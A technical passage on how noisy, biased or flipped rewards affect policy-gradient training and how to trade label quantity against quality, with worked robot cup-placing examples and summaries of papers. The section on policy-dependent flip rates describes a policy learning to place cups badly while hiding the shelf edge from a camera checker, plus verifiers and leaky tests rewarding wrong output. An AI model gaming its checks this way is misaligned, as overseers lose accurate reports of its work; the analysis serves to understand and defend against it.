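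REINFORCE estimates this derivative from trials by multiplying each reward by the derivative of the log-probability, which is 1 − p for metal and −p for glass. At p = 0.5, a trial with metal gives 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5 and a trial with glass gives −0.5 × 0.9 = −0.45. The average is 0.025, which matches the true derivative, but each estimate is about 20 times as large in magnitude.

Subtracting a baseline from the rewards reduces this scatter. With a baseline of 0.95, the two estimates are 0.5 × 0.05 and −0.5 × (−0.05), which both equal 0.025. A constant baseline never changes the average estimate, because the log-probability derivatives average to zero: p(1 − p) + (1 − p)(−p) = 0.

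In a rollout of H steps, let w_t be the gradient of the log-probability of the action at step t. The estimate from one rollout is

ĝ = w₀Ĝ₀ + γw₁Ĝ₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹w_{H−1}Ĝ_{H−1},

where Ĝ_t is the discounted sum of the observed rewards from step t onward. The update uses the average over K rollouts. Timor and colleagues print the estimator without the factors γᵗ. Its average then generally differs from the gradient of the discounted return, even if the rewards are perfect. With the factors in place, their theorem holds as stated.

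### Fresh noise adds only variance

Let each observed reward be r(s_t, a_t) + η_t, where the η_t are independent with mean zero and variance σ². Theorem 2 of Timor and colleagues states that this noise leaves the expected gradient unchanged and that

Var[ĝ] ≤ Var[ĝ without noise] + σ²HW²/(K(1 − γ)²).

The variance of a vector here means the sum of the variances of its coordinates. W² is the squared length of the longest vector w_t in each rollout, averaged over rollouts.

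The proof collects everything that a single noise term multiplies. The noise η_j at step j enters the return of every action up to that step, so its contribution to ĝ is η_j·v_j, with

v_j = γʲ(w₀ + w₁ + … + w_j).

With the trajectory fixed, only the noise is random. Each η_j has mean zero, so the sum of the terms η_j·v_j also has mean zero, and the noise leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The noise terms are independent, so the product of any two different ones averages to zero, and the variance of the sum is σ²(‖v₀‖² + … + ‖v_{H−1}‖²).

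If M is the length of the longest w_t in the rollout, then ‖v_j‖ is at most (j + 1)γʲM. This is no more than (1 + γ + … + γʲ)M, which is less than M/(1 − γ). The sum of ‖v_j‖² over all H values of j is therefore at most HM²/(1 − γ)². Averaging over trajectories replaces M² with W², and averaging K independent rollouts divides the variance by K.

In the bandit, H is 1, so there are no later rewards to discount and the added variance is σ²W²/K. At p = 0.5, W² is 0.25. If the noise in the scores has a standard deviation of 2 points, the added variance is 1/K. With the baseline of 0.95, there is no other variance, so the standard error of the gradient estimate is 1/√K. The gradient of 0.025 is then 1.96 standard errors from zero after about 6,100 trials, or about 3,100 for each cup. Comparing the two cups' average scores directly takes the same number of trials.

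For longer tasks the bound is very loose. With H = 100 and γ = 0.99, the bound on the added variance is 1,000,000σ²W²/K. If all the w_t have the same length, one can calculate the exact value, because log-probability gradients at different steps are uncorrelated. It is about 1,500σ²W²/K, some 660 times smaller. The exact value is still proportional to σ²/K, so halving the noise variance reduces the added variance as much as doubling the number of rollouts.

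The proof assumes that the noise is independent of the whole trajectory, including later actions. This is plausible when people score finished rollouts. If the policy sees each score and reacts to it, the expected gradient remains correct but the variance bound no longer follows. A rater who is equally strict at every step of a rollout also violates the assumptions. The errors then add up instead of partly cancelling, and the added variance can be up to H times the bound.

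### Bias changes the goal

Suppose instead that the observed reward is r(s, a) + b(s, a), with a fixed bias b. Let B(θ) be the expected discounted sum of b over a rollout of the policy with weights θ. Proposition 2 of Timor and colleagues gives the expected estimate as

g + ∇B(θ),

where g is the true gradient. The proof is short. REINFORCE has no access to the true reward, so on these data it estimates the gradient for a task whose reward is r + b. The expected return in that task is the true expected return plus B(θ), and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients.

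The average squared error of the estimate is

V/K + ‖∇B(θ)‖²,

where V is the variance of the estimate from one rollout. To see this, split the error into the deviation of the estimate from its own average and the fixed vector ∇B(θ). The deviation averages to zero, so the cross term vanishes. More rollouts shrink only V/K.

In the bandit, let the reward model overrate glass by 0.2, so the scores are 1.0 for metal and 1.1 for glass. B is 0.2(1 − p), and its derivative at p = 0.5 is −0.05. The expected estimate is 0.025 − 0.05 = −0.025, which has the right size but the wrong sign. The policy keeps moving towards the glass cup, and more trials only make that direction more certain. Thousands of trials can average out noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, but no number of trials can remove this bias, which is a tenth as large. A bias of 0.05 on the glass cup would only halve the gradient,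 because the metal cup would still have the higher score.

In the earlier glass-cup example, label noise left this kind of error in a trained reward model. Suppose the model estimates each cup's value by averaging 100 labels whose standard deviation is 2. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.28, so the model has about a 36% chance of ranking glass above metal. With 3,100 labels per cup, that chance falls to 2.5%.

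### Biases that do no harm

The damage depends on ∇B, so a bias matters only if changing the policy changes the bias's expected sum. A constant error c at every step is therefore harmless in the earlier never-ending task. It is also harmless if every rollout lasts H steps, because B then equals c(1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ) for every policy.

The same constant does harm if the policy can decide when the rollout ends. With γ = 0.99, the 8-point placement has a return of 4.8 after 50 steps and 2.9 after 100 steps. If the reward model adds 0.1 per step until the arm lets go, the returns rise to 8.8 and 9.3, so the slower placement now has the higher return.

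Another harmless form is potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analysed in 1999. Let φ(s) be any function of the state, and let the bias for a step from s to s′ be γφ(s′) − φ(s). For instance, a reward model might overpay each movement towards the shelf and take the same amount back for each movement away from it. Over a rollout, all the intermediate terms cancel:

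B = expected value of γᴴφ(s_H) − φ(s₀).

The policy does not affect the starting state s₀. The other term disappears if φ is zero at the end of the task, or if φ is bounded and the rollout is very long. In an imagined rollout of 15 steps with γ = 0.99, its weight is still 0.86, which would reward the policy for stopping in a state with a high φ. A value function trained on the same biased rewards can remove this term, because its prediction for s_H is then lower by φ(s_H). However, ordinary training does not force a reward model's errors to take this form.

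The glass-cup bias misleads the policy only when the arm can choose which cup to place. If a conveyor belt delivers one cup at a time and the arm must place whatever arrives, overrating glass adds scatter to the gradient estimates but doesn't change their average.

### Right-or-wrong rewards

Many rewards are either 1 or 0. A checker might test whether a cup is standing properly, and language models often train on rewards from a verifier, which is a program or second model that checks whether an answer is correct. An error by the checker or verifier flips the reward. Let ρ₀ be the false-positive rate, the probability that a wrong result gets a 1, and ρ₁ the false-negative rate, the probability that a correct result gets a 0.

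These flips do not have mean zero, because a wrong result can only gain from them and a correct one can only lose. But Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, show that with constant rates the expected observed reward is

ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)r,

where r is the true reward. The constant ρ₀ has no effect on the expected gradient, so the flips simply multiply the gradient by

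J = 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁.

J here is Youden's index, not the return, which an earlier formula also called J. If ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2, then J = 0.7, and the expected update keeps its direction but shrinks to 70% of its length. At J = 0, the reward carries no information. When J is negative, wrong results receive higher rewards on average than correct ones, so the policy learns to produce wrong results.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) concludes that for positive J the noise changes the speed of learning but not its outcome, which holds only if the reward is the whole objective. Training often includes a KL penalty, which subtracts β times a measure of the policy's distance from a reference policy. With this penalty, the optimal policy's odds of a correct result are e^(J/β) times the reference policy's odds. If the reference accuracy is 50% and β = 0.5, accuracy reaches 88% without flips but only 80% with J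 = 0.7. Multiplying β by J to get 0.35 restores the 88%.

El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove a similar loss of final accuracy for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for language models. GRPO samples several answers to the same question, subtracts the mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Flips increase this standard deviation most when nearly all answers are wrong or nearly all are right. At ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2, their formula gives 70% of the noise-free update for a question that the policy answers correctly half of the time. The update falls to 23% of its noise-free size for a question answered correctly 1% of the time, and to 17% for one answered correctly 99% of the time.

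### Correcting for flips

Cai and colleagues propose two corrections. The backward correction replaces the observed reward r̃ with

(r̃ − ρ₀)/(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁).

With the rates above, a 1 becomes 1.29 and a 0 becomes −0.14. A correct result then has an average reward of 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and a wrong one has an average of 0. But the correction multiplies the variance of the rewards by 1/J², which is about 2 here and 100 at J = 0.1.

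The forward correction needs only ρ₁. It multiplies the log-probability gradient by ρ₁ after a reward of 1 and by ρ₁ − 1 after a reward of 0, so the weights in the example are 0.2 and −0.8. To estimate ρ₁ during training, Cai and colleagues have a small language model recheck a random sample of rejected answers. Suppose the checker accepts 320 answers and rejects 400, and the model finds that 8 of 40 sampled rejections were wrong. Scaling this up to all 400 rejections gives an estimated 80 false negatives and a false negative rate of 80/(80 + 320), or 20%, provided that the accepted answers are right.

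When the flip rates are constant, the expected REINFORCE update already has the correct direction, and neither correction changes it. The forward weights are the observed reward minus 0.8, so that correction only subtracts a baseline, while the backward correction shifts and rescales the reward. Any benefit must come from the size of the update relative to the KL penalty, from variance in finite batches, or from the clipping that limits how far each update can move the policy. A wrong estimate of the constant rates likewise changes only the size of the expected update, as long as the estimated J is positive.

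In GRPO, standardising rewards within a group can cancel both corrections. If four answers receive the rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1, standardising gives 1, −1, −1 and 1, with or without either correction. Cai and colleagues therefore use a fixed or slowly changing scale instead of the group's own standard deviation.

El Mansouri and colleagues use the backward correction and either omit GRPO's division by the standard deviation or divide by an estimate Z instead. They compute Z by subtracting the variance that the flips added from the variance of the corrected rewards. They claim that dividing by Z recovers the noise-free GRPO update, but Z estimates a variance, not a standard deviation. At 50% accuracy the variance is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so dividing by Z makes the update twice as large as intended. Z can also be negative in a small group, which would reverse the update. For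 example, Z is −0.11 when ρ₀ = 0.2, ρ₁ = 0.3 and one of eight answers is accepted.

### When flip rates depend on the policy

Constant error rates are a strong assumption. Suppose a camera-based checker accepts 80% of good placements, 5% of bad placements in plain view, and 90% of bad placements where the gripper hides the edge of the shelf. If the gripper hides the edge in 2% of bad placements, the false-positive rate is 6.7% and J is 0.73, which looks safe. But a policy that places every cup badly while the gripper hides the edge earns an average reward of 0.9 per cup, and a perfect policy earns only 0.8. Once training has led to the first policy, the false-positive rate is 90% and J is −0.1.

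J therefore depends on both the checker and the policy. Cai and colleagues show that when errors depend on more than correctness, the expected update gains a covariance term that their corrections do not remove. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a verifier whose false-positive rate rises from 32% to 83% as the model it checks gets stronger. At the higher rate, J is positive only if the verifier accepts more than 83% of correct answers. An average J can also hide local failures. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a weak set of software tests had a positive J overall, yet close to half of the reward it gave by mistake went to code with real bugs.

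### From the theorems to imagined rollouts

Theorem 2 and Proposition 2 both assume that rollouts follow the true dynamics. Imagined rollouts follow the learned dynamics, so the expected update is the gradient of the return in the learned models. It differs from the true gradient by the gradient of the signed return gap. Fresh noise on imagined rollouts still averages out, but the average update converges to the learned models' gradient. Lemma 1 doesn't bound the difference between the two gradients, because it limits only the size of the return gap, not how quickly the gap changes with the policy's weights.

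In most of these systems, a trained reward model scores the imagined rollouts. Its errors are fixed, so Proposition 2 applies to them and Theorem 2 does not.

Clipping turns noise in the rewards into bias. Suppose only the metal cup's score is noisy, with a standard deviation of 2, and the system clips all scores to between 0 and 1. The noise can then lower the metal cup's score of 1.0 but cannot raise it. Its average score falls to 0.60 while the glass cup's score stays at 0.9, so the policy learns to pick the glass cup. Without clipping, the same noise would have left the expected gradient unchanged.

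The Dreamer systems have used several estimators. The original Dreamer of 2020 differentiates the imagined return through both learned models. Dreamer 2 uses REINFORCE for Atari games and differentiation for continuous control. The first version of the Dreamer 3 paper did the same, but the version published in *Nature* in 2025 uses REINFORCE for both.

Theorem 2 does not cover Dreamer 4, which uses a method called PMPO. PMPO uses only the sign of the advantage, which is the return minus the value function's prediction. It makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, so zero-mean noise can push the policy in the wrong direction. For example, if an action's true advantage is 0.5 and the noise is −1 in 90% of cases and +9 in the rest, the noise averages to zero but the observed advantage is negative 90% of the time.

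### Errors in the slope of the reward model

A method that differentiates through the reward model uses its slope, which can be wrong even where its values are nearly right. Suppose the model's error is 0.01·sin(1000s), where s is the position of the gripper. The error never exceeds 0.01, but its slope, 10·cos(1000s), reaches 10. If the true reward has a slope of 1, the reward model's slope has the wrong sign at about 47% of positions. Differentiating over several steps also multiplies the reward model's slope by the slopes of the dynamics model, which can enlarge the error further.

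REINFORCE uses only the values of the reward and is much less sensitive to this error. Suppose the policy chooses the position directly and varies it at random with a standard deviation of 0.01. This variation covers several periods of the sine, so the error nearly averages out for both methods. But in a single sample, the error in the gradient is typically about 7 with differentiation and 0.7 with REINFORCE, so differentiation needs about 100 times as many samples to average this particular error down to the same level. If the policy does not vary its actions, differentiation cannot average out the error and follows the wrong slope.

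This is a reason for smooth reward models that Lemma 1 does not capture. If the true reward and the reward model both have a Lipschitz constant of at most L, their slopes differ by at most 2L. A model with L = 1 could not have the sine error above.

### Noise added on purpose

Some methods add reward errors deliberately to make a policy explore. Wang and Li (2023), in *Exploration in Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Randomized Reward*, describe PlanEx, which adds a random function of state and action to a known reward. The function tends to be larger where the system has little data. PlanEx keeps the function fixed during planning, runs the resulting policy in the real environment, refits the dynamics model and draws a new function for the next round.

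This addition acts as a bias within one round because it stays fixed. It can send the policy to a poorly known region, whereas noise redrawn at every step would average out and leave the best plan unchanged. If the dynamics estimate is within its expected error range, each round has at least a 16% chance that the planned return is at least as high as the best real return. Wang and Li prove that such rounds are frequent enough to keep the total loss relative to the best policy roughly proportional to the square root of the number of interactions.

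The proof assumes a planner that always finds the best policy for the perturbed reward. The method also needs real interaction, because the new data correct the dynamics model in the regions the bonus made attractive. Dreamer 4 trains on a fixed set of recordings, so a policy that followed such a bonus into an unfamiliar region would collect no new data.

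## Many cheap labels or few clean ones

A project with a fixed labelling budget can buy accurate scores for a few rollouts or rough scores for many. The better choice depends on whether the policy learns from the scores directly or through a reward model. When people score each rollout directly, their random errors average out in the policy gradient. When the scores train a reward model, the errors have to average out during the fit, and the policy learns from whatever error is left. Timor and colleagues analyse only direct scoring, and they ran no experiment on the trade-off between label number and quality.

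### Fresh labels for every rollout

Let c be the price of all the reward labels for one rollout, and σ²(c) the variance of the label noise at that price. A budget B then pays for K = B/c rollouts. By Theorem 2, noise adds at most σ²HW²/(K(1 − γ)²) to the variance of the gradient estimate. Substituting K = B/c turns this into

cσ²(c) · HW²/(B(1 − γ)²).

The bound depends on the price c only through the product Φ(c) = cσ²(c), so the price that minimises Φ also minimises the bound. Timor and colleagues state this as Corollary 2 and work out three examples of how noise might fall with price.

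In the first example, noise variance follows a power law in price, σ² = A·c⁻ᵖ, which gives Φ = A·c¹⁻ᵖ. If p is above 1, doubling the price more than halves the variance, so the cleanest labels available are the best choice. If p is below 1, the cheapest labels are best. At p = 1, the price makes no difference. Averaging independent raters gives p = 1, since four raters cost four times as much as one and cut the variance to a quarter.

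The variance might also fall linearly, from σ₀² for nearly free labels to zero at a price c_max. Then Φ = σ₀²c(1 − c/c_max), which is zero at both ends and largest at c = c_max/2. By this measure, very cheap labels and perfect ones are equally good, and labels at half the maximum price are the worst.

In the last example, the noise has a floor, σ² = σ_floor² + A/c, so spending more per label cannot remove all of it. Here Φ = σ_floor²c + A, which rises with the price, so the cheapest labels are again the best choice. The corollary assumes that the floor is fresh noise, but in practice an error that money cannot remove may well be a bias, such as the one from a shared camera view, in which case extra rollouts do not help.

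### What Corollary 2 leaves out

Even with perfect labels, the gradient estimate varies from one rollout to the next, because the policy chooses its actions at random. Call this ordinary variance V for a single rollout, and let S(c) be the variance that label noise adds to it. Cheaper labels buy more rollouts, and more rollouts reduce both. The total variance is

(V + S(c))/K = c(V + S(c))/B.

Corollary 2 minimises only c·S(c) and omits the term cV. Including cV always favours cheaper labels, and it changes the answer in three of the five cases below.

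| Noise variance at price c | Best price by Corollary 2 | Best price for the total variance |
|---|---|---|
| A·c⁻ᵖ with p < 1 | lowest | lowest |
| A·c⁻ᵖ with p = 1 | any | lowest |
| A·c⁻ᵖ with p > 1 | highest | where S = V/(p − 1) |
| σ₀²(1 − c/c_max) | near zero, or c_max | near zero |
| σ_floor² + A/c | lowest | lowest |

For p = 2, for example, it is best to improve the labels only until their noise adds as much variance as the rollouts already have.

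Often the choice is simply between two kinds of label. Suppose clean labels cost c_clean per rollout and have no noise, while noisy ones cost c_noisy and add variance S. The noisy labels give the better gradient estimate if c_noisy(V + S) < c_clean·V, which is the same as

1 + S/V < c_clean/c_noisy.

For the same budget, noisy labels give a lower variance than clean ones if they increase the variance per rollout by a smaller factor than they reduce the price. Suppose the budget is 1,000, clean labels cost 10 per rollout, and noisy labels cost 1 per rollout but add variance S = 4V to the ordinary variance V. The budget buys 100 rollouts with clean labels, leaving a variance of V/100, or 0.01V. It buys 1,000 rollouts with noisy labels, leaving 5V/1,000, or 0.005V. Noisy labels therefore halve the variance, although selecting labels by Corollary 2 would favor the clean ones because their Φ is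 zero. If the clean labels also add some variance S_clean, noisy labels are better when (V + S)/(V + S_clean) is less than the clean price divided by the noisy price.

The ratio S/V depends on the training method as well as on the raters. In the earlier choice between a metal and a glass cup, scores with a standard deviation of 2 add a variance of 1 per trial. Without a baseline, V is about 0.23, so noisy scores are the better choice if clean ones cost more than 5.4 times as much. With the baseline of 0.95, V is zero when the policy picks each cup half of the time, and a single clean trial gives the exact gradient. Noisy labels are then never the better choice, whatever the prices, as long as the budget covers one clean trial. Few tasks are this extreme, but every improvement in the baseline lowers V and makes label noise matter more.

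A small pilot gives better estimates of S and V than the bound in Theorem 2, which is so loose for long tasks that it would make noisy labels look far worse than they are. Two people independently score the same rollouts, and for each rollout the project computes one gradient estimate from each person's scores. The rollout itself contributes equally to both estimates, so half their average squared difference is S. The variance of one person's estimates across rollouts is V + S, so subtracting S gives V.

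### When a rollout costs something too

So far a rollout has cost nothing except its labels. That is why some of the examples favour labels with a price near zero, which would buy an almost unlimited number of rollouts. If each rollout also has a fixed cost f, the budget pays for B/(c + f) rollouts, and the quantity to minimise becomes

(c + f)(V + S(c)).

Now an intermediate quality can be best. Suppose each rating costs 1, a single rating adds variance S₁, and n independent people rate every rollout. The price is then c = n and the noise is S₁/n. Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives

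n = √(fS₁/V).

With f = 4 and S₁ = 4V, the best number of raters per rollout is four. A budget of 1,000 covers 200 rollouts with one rater each, which gives a variance of 0.025V. With four raters each, it covers only 125 rollouts, but the variance falls to 0.016V. With sixteen, it covers 50 rollouts and the variance rises back to 0.025V. If rollouts were free, one rater per rollout would be best.

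At $72 an hour, a five-second placement by the robot arm costs 10 cents and a rating costs 60 cents, so the fixed cost f is one sixth of the cost of a rating. A second rating is then worth buying only if S₁ is more than 12 times V. Imagined rollouts should usually cost less than real ones, which strengthens the case for a single rating.

Even with a fixed cost, a mid-priced label is not always the best choice. If the noise S(c) falls linearly with the price c, the product (c + f)(V + S(c)) is a downward-opening parabola in c, so it is smallest at either the lowest or the highest price.

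### Labels that train a reward model

When labels train a reward model, only the fit can average out their noise. The simplest case is a linear reward, a weighted sum of d features such as the cup's distance from the edge and its tilt. If n labels have independent noise of variance σ² and n is much larger than d, the average squared error of the fitted reward is about

dσ²/n.

A budget B buys n = B/c labels, where c is now the price of one label, so the error is about d·cσ²(c)/B, or dΦ(c)/B. Φ(c) is the product from Corollary 2, and it omits no ordinary variance here, so the criterion suits this case better than the one for which Timor and colleagues derived it.

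It also shows that many noisy labels are not always better than a few clean ones. Each clean label of a linear reward gives an exact equation in d unknown weights, so d independent clean labels determine the reward exactly, which no finite number of noisy labels can do. With fewer than d clean labels, some of the weights remain undetermined, and noisy labels can be the better choice.

The table shows this for ten features, where clean labels cost 10 each and noisy labels cost 1 each. The features are independent and normally distributed, and the true rewards and the label noise each have a standard deviation of 2 points.

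| Budget | Clean labels | Squared error | Noisy labels | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 2.0 | 50 | 1.03 |
| 80 | 8 | 0.8 | 80 | 0.58 |
| 90 | 9 | 0.4 | 90 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 100 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 0.04 |

The choice flips between a budget of 80 and one of 90, although neither the prices nor the noise changes.

Real rewards are rarely an exact weighted sum of known features. Let M be the variance of the part of the reward that the model cannot express. This part acts much like extra noise in the fit, so the error from limited data is roughly d(M + σ²)/n. Noisy labels then win if 1 + σ²/M is below the price ratio, which is the break-even rule with M in place of V. The rule applies only when both budgets buy many more labels than the model has parameters, and for a neural network the true break-even ratio can be higher or lower than the rule gives.

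### New situations or repeated labels

Instead of paying for better raters, a project can ask several ordinary raters about the same placement and average their scores. The alternative is to spend the same money on placements that nobody has scored yet. Suppose N labels cover N/r placements, with r labels for each. The sampling error is then roughly

d(rM + σ²)/N.

Repetition leaves the noise term unchanged and multiplies the other term by r. New placements average out noise just as well and also expose the model to more of the variation among placements.

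In the glass-cup example, suppose the true scores of glass placements vary with a standard deviation of 1 and a single label has noise of 1.5. The average score for glass has a typical error of 0.18 if we label 100 placements once each, and 0.25 if we label 25 placements four times each. Repeated labels also give the model no information about kinds of cup missing from the sample.

The experimental literature is less unanimous than this calculation. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, studied labels with two possible values, combined by majority vote. If each rater is right with probability 0.7, three raters reach a correct majority with probability

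0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

When each rater is 90% accurate, a majority vote of three is already right 97% of the time, and further votes add little. A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best rater in it. If three raters are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, their majority is right 78.8% of the time, so the best rater alone would be slightly more accurate and need only one label.

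Sheng and colleagues then trained decision trees on 12 datasets with simulated labelling errors. Relabelling examples sometimes worked better than labelling new ones, even when the unlabelled examples were free. When examples cost something to prepare, labelling every example several times could help considerably, as the formula with a fixed cost f would suggest. Choosing which examples to label again generally worked better than giving every example the same number of labels.

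Their result for free examples conflicts with the linear calculation, possibly because the learning methods differ. A least-squares linear fit averages neighbouring labels, whether or not they belong to the same example. A decision tree can grow a branch around a single wrong label, so it benefits more from labels already cleaned by a vote.

*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) uses the classifier being trained to estimate which workers are reliable. The algorithm trains a classifier on the raw labels and compares each worker's labels with the classifier's predictions. It then trains again, giving less weight to labels from workers who often disagree with those predictions. This requires many labels per worker but only one per example. The paper also derives an error bound for two classes and equally good workers. With a large enough budget, one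 label per example is optimal under this bound if workers are right at least 82.5% of the time. At 82.5% accuracy, the bound is almost the same for one, two and three labels per example.

In their experiments, single labels worked best even at much lower accuracy. In one test on the ten-class image dataset CIFAR-10, 20% of the simulated workers always answered correctly and the rest guessed, so a label was right only 28% of the time. For a fixed number of labels, their algorithm still did best with one label per image. An older method, which evaluates workers only by comparing them with each other, improved as the number of labels per image rose from one to five. Single labels also worked best on ImageNet, with a budget of 1.2 million simulated labels, and on MS-COCO, with 35,000 annotations by real workers.

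The MS-COCO data also show that repeated labelling cannot correct every error. The task was to name the objects in a picture, scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed objects and false alarms. Given all nine workers' annotations for every training image, Khetan and colleagues' algorithm scored 0.451, while a model trained on the final, corrected annotations scored 0.512. Nine votes would remove most independent mistakes by workers who are usually right, so the gap suggests that workers tended to overlook the same objects.

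These studies all concern classification. For reward models, they mainly suggest that the number of labels per situation should depend on how much effort it takes to get a new situation. Imagined rollouts and stored recordings supply new situations with almost no effort, which favours one label each. A situation that takes an hour to set up on a real robot is worth labelling several times.

### What a wrong comparison costs

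Many reward models learn from comparisons, in which a wrong label names the worse of two trajectories. Suppose two trajectories are nearly tied, so that a clean label prefers the better one with probability ½ + δ, where δ is small. If each label then flips at random with probability ρ, the better trajectory wins with probability

½ + (1 − 2ρ)δ.

Flipping a fraction ρ of the labels shrinks the signal by the factor 1 − 2ρ, while the variance of a label stays close to ¼, so measuring the preference equally well takes 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many labels. One clean label is worth about 2.8 noisy ones with 20% flips and 25 with 40% flips. Noisy labels are therefore better value only if each costs less than 36% of the price of a clean one at a 20% error rate, or less than 4% at a 40% error rate.

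Random label flips do more harm when one trajectory is clearly preferred. If clean labels favour that trajectory 95% of the time, they hardly vary, so the flips add most of the noise. Under the Bradley-Terry model, measuring the difference in return equally well then takes about 10 times as many labels if 20% are flipped as it would with clean labels.

Flip rates among human raters are hard to observe, but the rate at which raters agree limits how high they can be. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) gives typical agreement rates of 60% to 75% for comparisons of language-model answers. If all disagreement came from independent random flips of an otherwise certain answer, the agreement rate a would equal 1 − 2ρ(1 − ρ). The number of noisy labels needed to match one clean label on a near-tied comparison, 1/(1 − 2ρ)², would then equal 1/(2a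 − 1), which is 2 at 75% agreement and 5 at 60%. Some disagreement arises because the answers are about equally good, so the true flip rates are probably lower.

Label errors can hurt small datasets more than these figures suggest. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2021 finding by Kimin Lee and colleagues that corrupting just 10% of the comparisons can drastically reduce performance in simulated robot control. By the formula for near-ties, 10% flips should require only 1.6 times as many labels as clean data would. But that formula does not describe the effect of flips in such tests, because the simulated teacher always prefers the trajectory with the higher true reward, even when the difference is tiny. Its clean labels therefore contain no randomness, much like the exact labels of a linear reward.

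Cheng and colleagues reduce the damage by comparing each label with the reward model's prediction. Their method drops labels that strongly disagree with the prediction and reverses those that disagree most. It allows larger disagreements early in training, when the policy keeps reaching unfamiliar states, because a correct label for a new kind of state can look like a mistake. They report better results than existing methods on six simulated tasks with randomly flipped labels.

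### Label noise that survives the fit

Coste and colleagues tested how much harm flipped labels do after a reward model learns from them. A large reward model served as the true reward, and smaller ones learned from 46,000 of its comparisons, with either correct labels or 25% of them reversed. For near-ties, it takes 4 labels to match one clean label when 25% are flipped, so the noisy dataset was equivalent to roughly 11,500 clean comparisons.

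They then generated up to 12,500 answers to each question and kept the one that the small reward model scored highest. Compared with using a single model, averaging the scores of five reward models trained with different seeds raised the final quality by up to about 30% with correct labels and up to about 75% with flipped ones. Some of the error in the fitted models therefore differed between seeds and partly cancelled out. Averaging also prevented over-optimisation, in which the model's score keeps rising while the true reward falls, but only when the labels were correct. With flipped labels, all five models had learned from the same wrong labels, and averaging cannot remove a shared error.

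Errors in real preference data are also less evenly spread than random flips. In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on a public dataset of human comparisons. In about a quarter of the training pairs, the models' average score was higher for the answer people had rejected than for the one they had chosen, even after training on those labels.

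To check the labels, they had GPT-4 judge validation pairs sorted in the same way. It agreed with the human label on 96% of pairs in the group with the highest average, 54% in the group nearest zero and 16% in the group with the lowest. They also trained new reward models on separate slices of the training data. On the validation set, models trained on the lowest 20% of pairs did worse than chance, and those trained on the next 20% performed at about chance.

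Part of this follows from the sorting, since a model trained only on pairs that contradict the general pattern will predict the opposite of that pattern. GPT-4 may also share preferences with the reward models. Still, the results suggest that a project could make better use of extra labels by sending a second rater the pairs on which label and model disagree most, rather than relabelling every pair. Sheng and colleagues also found an advantage for selective relabelling.

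### Mixing weak and clean labels

The linear example suggested buying noisy labels on a small budget and clean ones on a large budget. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) found the same pattern in language models, and found that a mixture was best on budgets in between. They finetuned Llama-3 8B, a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters, to answer yes-or-no versions of standard language tasks. In an invented currency, clean labels cost $1 each and weak labels, which came from a much smaller model, cost $0.10 each. They trained Llama on the weak labels first and then on the clean ones.

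| Budget | Best accuracy | Weak share of the labels | Weak share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% | about half |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% | about 4% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% | 0% |

The accuracies are averages over three tasks, with standard deviations of 1 to 3 points. Mallen and Belrose explain the pattern by diminishing returns. The model quickly learns what the task is from weak labels, but once it has nearly converged on them, a dollar is better spent on a clean label. On the middle budget, buying clean labels for the examples about which the half-trained model was least certain raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, a difference within the spread between runs.

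The budget at which clean labels become the better choice depends on the model's existing knowledge. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, 256 or 1,024 clean examples did not reliably elicit the 8-billion-parameter model's knowledge but were enough to elicit most of a 70-billion-parameter model's. GPT-4o mini reached 92% with about ten examples, the minimum that OpenAI's finetuning service accepts. A reward model built on a strong pretrained model may therefore need fewer clean labels than its size suggests, because the labels mainly have to indicate which of its existing abilities to use.

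Two differences limit how far this result applies to reward models. The weak labels come from a small language model that repeats its mistakes on similar questions, so their errors are systematic rather than random. The test also measured accuracy on a fixed set of questions, whereas training a policy against a reward model would push it toward inputs on which the reward model is wrong.

### Labels that cost nothing

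The easiest way to label a step is to guess its reward. *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies learning from a fixed set of recordings when only some of them have rewards. Its method gives every unlabelled step a reward of zero and trains on all the data, which the paper calls "surprisingly effective" on a range of single-task and multi-task problems.

This is less surprising when rewards are sparse. In a 100-step cup placement, the reward is zero until the arm releases the cup, so labeling every step zero is right for 99 of them and gives the learner many more transitions to learn from. But the one wrong label falls on the only step that can earn a reward, and the error is a bias because it always lowers the reward of a good placement.

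Suppose one way of gripping the cup always earns a reward of 1, and the data contain 100 labelled and 300 unlabelled examples of it. Filling in the missing rewards with zeros gives this grip an average reward of 0.25. Another grip that earns 0.5, with every example labelled, then looks twice as good. More data with the same share of missing labels would not change this. The paper proposes reweighting the unlabelled data and reports that optimised weights reduce the reward bias and improve the policy, both in its theoretical bound and in experiments.

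A dynamics model that is separate from the reward model can learn from unlabelled transitions as they are, so there is less reason to make up rewards for them.

### A procedure for choosing

The following steps combine the derivations above with the experimental findings. Nobody has tested them as a whole in imagination training.

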